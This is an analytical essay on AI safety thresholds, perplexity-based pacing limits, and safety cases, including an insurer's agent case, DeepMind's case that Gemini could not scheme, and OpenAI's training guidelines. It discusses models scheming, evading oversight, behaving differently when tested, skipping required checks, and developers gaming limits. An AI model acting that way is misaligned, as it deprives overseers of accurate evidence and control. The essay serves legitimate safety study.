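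One can reasonably argue against fixing conditions too precisely. In 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, because such tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted. It asked its staff instead for an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. In the same revision, it changed the consequence of reaching a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without help. Reaching it now led to further investigation instead of stronger safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought that the abilities it had first described needed those safeguards. That may well have been correct. But a company can more easily persuade itself of the conclusion it prefers when it is judging an argument instead of a test result, and Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment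 may be very different from another's. Precise conditions make sense wherever there is something to count, and the insurer has plenty to count, but they are much harder to set for automated AI research.

### When AI does the research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research addresses the worry that models could build better models, which would do research even faster, and that every other danger would therefore arrive sooner than planned.

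Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably for reasons that involve automated research.

Suppose the researchers cost $1 billion a year. Models that could do all their work for $4 billion would meet the substitution condition, and models that needed $6 billion would not. Anthropic is unlikely to test this by going without its researchers for six months, so somebody has to judge what the models *could* do. Requiring models to do "all" the work also sets the threshold very late. If models could do the work of 95% of the researchers while the other 5% chose the projects, the condition would still be unmet.

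Anthropic also had trouble with an earlier, lower threshold, set at entry-level research work. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That comparison was a sensible substitute for the threshold, because people can usually agree that one model is clearly better than another even when they can't agree on how either could affect a research department.

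#### Why doubling means 81

The acceleration condition requires double the previous rate of progress. In a footnote, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which makes a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the scaleup for that year would be about 81 (9 × 9) rather than 18 (2 × 9). In general, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by g, a year at double the rate multiplies it by g².

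The footnote adds that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate. For example, if AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms, they would become 9 times as efficient in a year. With computing power still growing 3-fold, the total gain would be 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the normal rate because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. Doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain. If computing power grew no faster than usual, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach that, or three times as fast as before.

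Anthropic also needs a way to measure progress across models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one score, a method it introduced with Claude Mythos Preview. The method assigns each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale, so it can be used to compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. The rate of progress is the slope of the best ability scores over time.

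A rise in the rate of AI progress doesn't show what caused the rise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the institute's own version of the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Few people would call that automated research, yet it would nearly have met a rule that required only a doubling of the rate. Anthropic therefore requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It also compares the new rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If the rate after April 2024 is that baseline, doubling it means reaching nearly four times the earlier rate.

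#### The revisions of April and July 2026

In February, the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that the doubling could refer to either AI capabilities progress or researcher productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. It said on its website that this did not significantly change the substance, though it referred to "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. A reader who thought the threshold meant doubled productivity would have expected it to be met much sooner.

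The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI progress is steady or even slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. In the footnote's terms, progress might have dropped to 3-fold a year, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. If other factors keep slowing progress about as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

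The reasoning works for runaway progress, but the threshold also serves other purposes. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold. The company must then get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model. Otherwise, it needs a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The same label determines when Anthropic has to match the safeguards of careful competitors. In the example above, AI accounts for half of all progress, so outsiders would have good reason to examine how Anthropic supervises it, even if the pace is steady. The policy mentions that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible. One could be based on the monthly share of experiments that models design and run without a person's approval.

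OpenAI and Google DeepMind have attempted the same definition:

| Framework | Models replace researchers | Progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost | Double the rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI (Critical), April 2025 | A superhuman research agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
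| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI's speed condition is the easiest to check because it has a number and a fixed baseline year, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, the company would already have made what was then fifteen months of progress. Google's word "substantially" leaves room for the same kind of argument as the insurer's first draft.

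### How much room to leave

If a developer acts only when a model reaches the dangerous level, any delay or error in testing means acting too late. A *safety margin* is the gap between the point where the developer acts and the point where it expects harm.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, expressed its safety margin in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The company planned to test its models each time effective compute grew 4-fold, and to set its warning thresholds so that a model reaching one would still need about 6 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model fell just short of a threshold in one test, its effective compute could therefore grow 4-fold before the next test and would still have to grow about another 1.5-fold before the model became dangerous.

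How much time that leaves depends on the pace of progress. At 9-fold growth a year, a factor of 1.5 lasts a little over two months, and at 81-fold, about one. A margin measured in compute therefore gives people less time as progress speeds up, even though they will need time most when progress is fastest.

Anthropic dropped the 6-fold figure in October 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluations was too immature for confident predictions about how large the gap should be. Its new policy asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. In a first-year review published at the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6-fold margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

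Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the conclusion is less convincing. Engineers who are unsure of a bridge's strength usually make it stronger, and uncertainty about the right margin is likewise a reason to choose a generous one. Staff may treat a fixed number as better founded than it is, but Anthropic could have kept the 6 and labelled it a guess.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for the main systemic risks. The tiers must be based on model capabilities, and may also use a model's tendencies or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. Signatories must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but requires it to allow for changes in the risk itself (such as a model that improves after testing),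 weaknesses in the assessment (such as poor elicitation), and safeguards that people manage to get around.

The insurer can quantify the second of those. If its auditors find only four in five unauthorised changes, they would find an average of 1.6 a week at the tolerated rate of two, and a trigger of five would go off about one week in 42. The insurer thought it had chosen one week in 19, so its condition is laxer than it intended. Lowering the trigger to four would make it go off about one week in 13. With this margin, an agent within tolerance would set off roughly four alarms a year.

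### Limiting models by how well they predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a condition that appears to avoid most of these difficulties because it uses a single number that every developer already measures. *Perplexity* describes how well a model predicts text. To measure it, the developer runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each actual next *token* (a word or part of a word). The average of −log p is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as the uncertainty of a coin toss.

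On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects further transformative ones at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

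Perplexity is useful as a trigger because a developer knows it before the later stages of training and long before release, and because it can't run out of questions as a benchmark can. It also shows changes of pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old pace but would take seven weeks at the new one, which leaves very little time to agree on what to do next.

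#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The measure covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, not the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan's figures, reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show how much this omission can matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

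Kaplan also thinks a developer could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and since −log 0 is infinite, one Z in the test text makes the perplexity infinite, even if the model is extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler versions exist, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is meant to evade the limit.

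Honest measurements can also mislead. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 350. If one splits the page into 500 tokens and the other into 700, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second looks far more advanced. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text.

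Kaplan's remaining objection is that if the limit keeps developers from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong ends. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights a related problem from Kaplan's reply, which is that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues make the same point and worry that somebody could steal those unused methods, or that a company could use them all at once when the limit loosened.

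In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that, among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If that estimate holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a limit has pushed everyone towards other methods.

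Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures makes most sense if crossing the limit on any one of them is enough to stop a model. A limit of 140 on Anthropic's index would have stopped o1 and o3 but not GPT-4.5, which a suitable limit on loss would have caught. A developer trying to evade the limits would then have to disguise both numbers, and hiding a finished product's capability tends to hurt sales.

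The proposal from Altman and Brockman still fails some of the tests that the insurer's second draft passes. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple version, in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that perplexity is at least a concrete number, and so harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

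## Writing a safety case that says when it no longer holds

How easy a safety case is to game depends a good deal on how its author writes it. A reader should be able to find the weakest step and the date or event after which nobody may rely on the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the format to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Carmakers and health services have since adopted it. Some of their cases are very long, but the insurer's fits on two pages.

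### The insurer's case, step by step

The insurer's first attempt at a top claim is "The agent is safe for our customers". Nobody could check that, so the author replaces it:

> From 6 April to 5 July, version 4.2 of the agent makes at most 1 unauthorised change in 10,000 tasks when editing the records of our own policyholders.

The insurer next describes the agent's setting. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, usually with the parts the designer controls inside and everything else outside. Nobody is responsible for some risks if the boundary is too small, and the engineers have to answer for things they can't influence if it is too large. The insurer puts the agent, its permissions, the audit log and the auditors inside, and the customers outside. It then writes down that it expects typed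 requests from policyholders, records from its own database, and about 20,000 tasks a week. Long adds that engineers usually consider only intended use. The insurer must also consider misuse, because fraudsters will type requests too.

The insurer tested version 4.1, which the supplier has since replaced. So from 23 March the insurer runs a trial of version 4.2 on live requests, with auditors checking each change before the agent saves it. After 30,000 tasks they have found nothing wrong, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate at no more than 1 in 10,000. The author breaks the top claim into five smaller ones and asks colleagues to attack each one. A *defeater* is a fact or doubt that would break a step of the case.

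| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met the tolerance in the trial | 30,000 checked tasks, no unauthorised change found | The auditors may have missed some |
| The trial resembled ordinary work | Live requests, same permissions | The agent may behave better when it suspects a test |
| Outsiders can't easily trick the agent | Two testers tried for five days and failed | They did not try forged documents, and an attacker could take longer |
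| The agent at work is the one in the trial | A version check every morning | The supplier could alter the model and keep the version number |
| Someone will notice if the agent gets worse | The weekly audit | The log may be missing changes |

The first defeater turns out to be true. When the insurer plants false changes, its auditors find about four in five. The 30,000 clean tasks therefore count as 24,000, and the bound rises to 1 in 8,000, or 2.5 failures a week, which is over the tolerance. The insurer extends the trial to 37,500 tasks. The auditors finish on 5 April and again find no failures, so the claim stands.

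The second defeater, that the agent recognized the trial as a test, probably doesn't hold. The agent skips the identity check less often when it knows it is being tested, but in the trial it skipped the check in 6% of jobs, the same rate as in ordinary work.

The insurer deals with forged documents by narrowing the setting so that the agent can no longer open attachments. To catch silent changes to the model, it sends the agent the same 200 requests every morning and compares the answers with the previous day's. To test the log, it makes a few known changes each day and checks that they appear. The doubt about a patient attacker remains, because nobody can show that a sixth day of attacks would have failed. The author records it as a doubt the insurer has accepted and names the manager who accepted it.

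The case ends with a paragraph that many safety cases lack:

> This case expires on 5 July. It becomes void sooner if the supplier changes the model, if we give the agent a new tool or permission, if anyone other than our own policyholders can send it requests, or if any assumption above proves false. While we have no valid case, staff approve every change.

The expiry date covers slow changes that trigger none of the other conditions, such as fraudsters learning what works. The three-month limit is a guess. The other conditions can void the case even when the agent is working perfectly. If the supplier releases version 4.3 in May and it scores better on every benchmark, the case is still void, because all the evidence is about 4.2.

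Under this strict rule, staff would have to approve changes by hand for about half the year if the supplier updated the model every month, because each new trial takes about two weeks. The insurer's best remedy is to negotiate for the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one. Exempting small updates would be careless, because the safety case would soon describe an agent the insurer no longer uses.

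### How doubt adds up

An argument with many steps can be much weaker than any single step. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, and its author is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Without assuming the ten claims are independent, the author can guarantee only a 50% chance that all of them are true. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, and if no two are ever false together, the chance that one of them is false is 50%. In general, the chance that every claim is true is at least 1 minus the sum of each claim's chance of being false. If the claims were only ever false all at once, from a single cause, the chance that all ten are true would be 95%. To guarantee 95% for the whole case, the author needs to be 99.5% sure of each claim.

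The probability that all five of the insurer's claims are true is 77% if they are independent and at least 75% if they are not. They are not independent, because careless auditors would spoil both the trial and the weekly audit. This dependence raises the joint probability, but it also means that one fault would remove both the evidence of safety and the means of noticing a problem.

These figures measure how far the argument supports its conclusion, not how likely the system is to be safe.

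A related calculation shows how doubt about the argument affects the risk itself. Say the insurer is 95% sure that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. (Strictly, a 95% bound from a test is a statement about the method's error rate, but people tend to read it as a degree of belief.) What should it assume about the remaining 5%? Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment*, worked out the most cautious answer, which is that if the claim is wrong, the system always fails. With doubt d and claimed failure rate p, the probability of failure on a given task is then at most

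(1 − d) × p + d × 1

With d = 0.05 and p = 0.0001, this comes to 0.0501, or about 5%. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. If the insurer improved the agent a hundredfold, to 1 failure in a million, the total would still be about 5%, while halving the doubt would reduce it to about 2.5%.

A more sensible worst case for the 5% doubt is that the trial was unrepresentative and the true failure rate is 1 in 100. Taking the 5% literally would mean a thousand unauthorised changes a week, which is implausible for an agent that has just done 37,500 tasks without a known failure. With the 1 in 100 assumption, the total expected rate is about 1 in 1,700, or 12 failures a week. That is six times the tolerance, and 84% of it comes from the 5% doubt.

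For catastrophic risks, the calculation matters more because nobody has a long, failure-free trial to rely on. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the chance of a disaster this year is at most 1 in 100,000, but thinks it could be 1 in 100 if its safety argument is flawed. The overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000, so a risk report that gives only the 1 in 100,000 figure understates the risk by a factor of fifty.

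### Defeaters and leftover doubt in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for writing safety cases, partly to deal with authors who look only for evidence that supports their case. They want safety cases to give *indefeasible* confidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which applies the method to a real AI safety case, explains this as meaning that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion.

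The author breaks each claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, and adds a *side-claim* at every step to explain why the smaller claims are enough. At the insurer, a side-claim would be "If the agent met the tolerance in the trial, and its work since then is similar to the trial work, it meets the tolerance now". Writing this out makes the author notice how much the argument depends on that similarity.

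The author then looks for defeaters. Some contradict a claim directly (many addresses turn out to be wrong). Others weaken the evidence (the auditors miss one change in five) or show that it doesn't bear on the claim (the trial used the wrong records). The author investigates each defeater and keeps a written record. If the defeater turns out to be mistaken, the record stays in the case so that reviewers don't have to repeat the work. If it holds, the author has to change the argument, the system or the claim.

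*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) allows a developer to accept the doubts that still remain as residual doubts, provided the developer judges each one consciously and records the judgement in the case. This is sensible, but a hurried developer could accept its worst problem this way instead of resolving it. A reviewer short of time should probably read the list of accepted doubts first.

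The method also checks for weak evidence by estimating how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The insurer's original 3,000 tests are weak evidence by this measure. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 74% chance of passing them all, and one that fails twice as often still has a 55% chance, so a clean result is good evidence that an agent isn't terrible but almost no evidence that it isn't mediocre.

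#### Should anyone put a number on confidence?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement captures confidence in a case. They allow probabilities for evidence and claims, used alongside checks of the logic and a search for defeaters.

Graydon and Holloway (2017) are more sceptical. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they found that inventors of such techniques usually supported them with an example whose answer looked plausible, rather than with an experiment or a historical comparison. They showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers, and recommended more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to field a critical system.

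The 60% figure shows one way this can happen. If the author merges the ten claims into five broader ones and again feels 95% sure of each, the joint figure rises to 77% with no new evidence. An average can also hide one very bad claim among nine good ones. The 95% is usually a gut estimate, and multiplying gut estimates doesn't make them more reliable.

These objections are good reasons not to approve a system on the grounds that its case scored 96%. They are weaker against using the arithmetic to criticise a case. A developer that says it is "confident" in each of twenty steps should have to explain how confident it is in all of them together, and rough numbers are enough to show that this combined confidence may be low. They also show what to work on next. In the insurer's case, checking whether live requests are changing would help much more than running another thousand tests on tidy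 records.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers would reject. A case of this kind only has to show that a model couldn't cause severe harm if it schemed, which is easier than showing that it has good goals.

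The argument is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, and that the model lacked at least one of them. The first is stealth (the ability to get round human oversight) at the level of the most skilled people, and the second is situational awareness (knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching). DeepMind supported the claim that the model lacked at least one by testing models on stand-in tasks, where they showed no worrying level of either ability.

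A schemer would need both abilities, so the case holds if either is missing. This is the reverse of the ten-claim problem. If DeepMind were 90% sure each ability was missing, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 99% sure at least one was missing. If a single flaw, such as failing to get the models to do their best, could spoil both sets of tests, the figure could be as low as 90%.

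#### How the reviewers worked

Six outsiders, led by Stephen Barrett of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the case's top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but was otherwise little involved.

The team members first read the case separately and noted their concerns, before a shared method could influence them. They then built their own model of the system and identified four routes by which it might cause serious harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the developer's conclusion. Two members formally weighed the strength of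 the test evidence. They found that this helped them think but produced no directly useful result, and they recommend it only if there is time.

#### What the reviewers found

The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument openly and releasing its tests. They objected mostly to what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that without an agreed definition, DeepMind had to say what it meant, and they chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

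They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards, or what "internal deployment" included. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail, so internal deployment could mean a few researchers using a model or a model editing code across the company, and these need very different arguments. It was also unclear whether the case covered people misusing a scheming model, or harm from plain mistakes.

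The reviewers then challenged the premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. In two software failures, one bad change got past ordinary controls without anybody hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

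Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, and that a model trying to cause one would have to know which change would go undetected. But knowing that might take far less skill than fooling expert colleagues for months. DeepMind described its evidence for the premise as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind observed that oversight of human employees has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled saboteurs.

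The reviewers' concern about time is the most serious for anyone who wants to use such a case later. DeepMind's model card assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. But situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so DeepMind is working to give its models the abilities whose absence the case depends on. The reviewers wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, which is the purpose of the insurer's last paragraph. This argument would be hard to make for a current model, given how often awareness of being tested seemed to affect Mythos 5.2's choices.

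The reviewers also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. The case was useful as research because outsiders found its weak points, but if DeepMind relied on it, the release decision had the same weak points. The reviewers saw only public documents, and some of what they found missing may exist inside the company. But if a safety case doesn't name the decision it supports, nobody is obliged to reconsider that decision when a defeater turns up.

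### Does the person deciding understand the case?

A manager can sign a sound safety case without understanding it. This risk is growing because companies are in a hurry and language models can now write a convincing case in minutes. In the past, somebody had to understand a system to write a good case for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that we can no longer safely assume that somebody did, and that decision-makers should have to show what they understand.

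They list four things a decision-maker needs to grasp:

| Object of understanding | What the insurer's manager should be able to explain |
|---|---|
| The safety justification | Why 37,500 clean tasks support a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
| The system in its context | What the agent can edit, and who can send it requests |
| The decision | What happens to customers and staff if the manager says yes, or no |
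| The choice of frame | Why the question is "agent or staff?" and not "agent alone or agent with approval?" |

The last of these is easy to overlook. A manager asked only whether to switch the agent on may never consider keeping staff approval for changes to beneficiaries, even though keeping it could remove most of the financial risk.

The team then writes down why the shared understanding is good enough. The argument has to be consistent, rest on facts, and either agree with what outsiders know or explain why it doesn't. The team also has to list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are true enough for the purpose. For instance, the insurer treats its tasks as independent. This is false whenever one customer sends several requests, but it does little harm unless that becomes common.

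The decision-maker signs a personal statement, which is itself a small safety case. Its top claim, based on that shared document, is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". For each of the four objects, the decision-maker must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. An examiner might ask the insurer's manager to predict what would happen to the case if the supplier changed the model overnight. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters. It has a place for unease that the decision-maker can't yet justify, because that unease may lead to a new defeater.

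Barrett and colleagues tried this out on an invented firm, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of their software. The danger was that the agent might be scheming. Team members worked through the decision in assigned roles, using DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component. They dropped an inherited assumption about oversight and faced difficult questions about timing: how long it would take to respond after detecting a problem, whether the model could become more capable while the claim was still in force, and what to do about code already inside robots that customers had bought.

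That last question shows why deployers need their own case. RobotCorp could shut off the agent in a minute, but the agent's code would keep moving robot arms in other people's factories. Working out whether it understood enough led the team to change the decision, the system and the argument. The team also found that firms like RobotCorp would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, and that frontier developers don't currently supply these cases.

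The team did not try the proposed examinations on anyone, so we don't know whether they are practical or whether they would distinguish a manager who understands the safety case from one who has been well briefed. The company was fictional, and the people who invented the method also judged how well it worked. A real chief executive with a launch date would be harder to examine. Still, asking an executive to predict what would void the case takes ten minutes, and a company could do this without adopting the rest of the method.

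### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The cases so far concern systems that already exist. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult.

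The documentation should cover three layers of protection, the journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The first is training the model to behave well, which includes finding and fixing training tasks that reward cheating, and tracking whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The second is containment, meaning several layers of security around the model that testers continually try to break through. The third is live monitoring sensitive enough to catch known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do during training, testing and internal use, so that investigators can reconstruct events.

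The rules for deciding are more unusual. A colleague looks for flaws in the case and writes a *dissent report* with an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. Then several senior people review the case, including the head of research for that area or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. Leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

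OpenAI has also decided in advance what should happen when a case stops holding. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, the company should immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline, the affected run should pause automatically. An automatic pause is better than the insurer's arrangement, in which the agent carries on until a manager stops it. But it still depends on an alert, and the monitoring targets kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knows about.

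A misaligned model can also do damage after its own training has stopped, if other models learned from its output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes a requirement to trace everything such a model has influenced, including data it generated and answers it graded, so that OpenAI can undo the effects. After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to find the cause through experiments on the training process. The company would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions when the investigation ends.

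OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expects to revise them. The dissent report may be the hardest part to write honestly, because its author has to tell powerful colleagues that their run should stop. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a dissenter who fears for their job is likely to write a milder report.

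### Where AI safety cases depart from established practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that most AI safety cases leave out much of the method that other industries use. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs at the end, to show that a finished model is safe to deploy. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence for that. A typical AI safety case consists almost entirely of test results.

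Their other complaints are about how safety cases are written and used. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Another proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, although regulators originally liked them because they fit each system's circumstances. They worry about "paper safety", in which a company writes the case to confirm a decision it has already made. They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in dangerous industries, and that this justification holds only if the researchers use those industries' methods. Ziosi and colleagues have a similar concern about AI risk management in general, where new practices often fit poorly with established ones.

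The criticism about timing is convincing, and it has grown stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute observed in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development (AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply while a model is still in training. But they begin at reinforcement learning, when the developer has already chosen the model's design and finished most of its pretraining.

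It is less clear that AI developers could follow the older method if they tried. An aircraft engineer knows what each part is for and roughly how it breaks, but Long, who is also at York, argues that applying safety engineering to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. Even defining the system's boundary is difficult. The insurer could do this quickly because its agent can only edit records. A model that can write programs, start copies of itself and persuade people to help does not stay inside the parts its designer controls.

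Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and argues against using safety cases to decide when AI development should stop. Under the plan Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and halts development if it can't. Westover objects that this would halt development too late. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it has deployed anything dangerous, and other countries might not have time to coordinate if the halt came as a surprise. Westover also thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The cases would therefore rest on confusing personal judgements made under heavy commercial pressure, and companies would carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

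If auditors applied the rule strictly, the lack of a compelling case would be a reason to halt, and the plan would stop dangerous models very effectively. Westover expects auditors to apply it less strictly. The DeepMind review gives some support to both views. Six part-time outsiders found serious gaps in a carefully written case, so auditors can recognise a weak one. But they published their findings in April 2026, about a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and had no power over its release. Auditors who could block a launch would face pressure that these reviewers didn't. They would also need to decide in advance how to respond to the most likely result, a case with some good evidence and several doubts that nobody can settle before the deadline.

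## Deciding when the evidence is inconclusive

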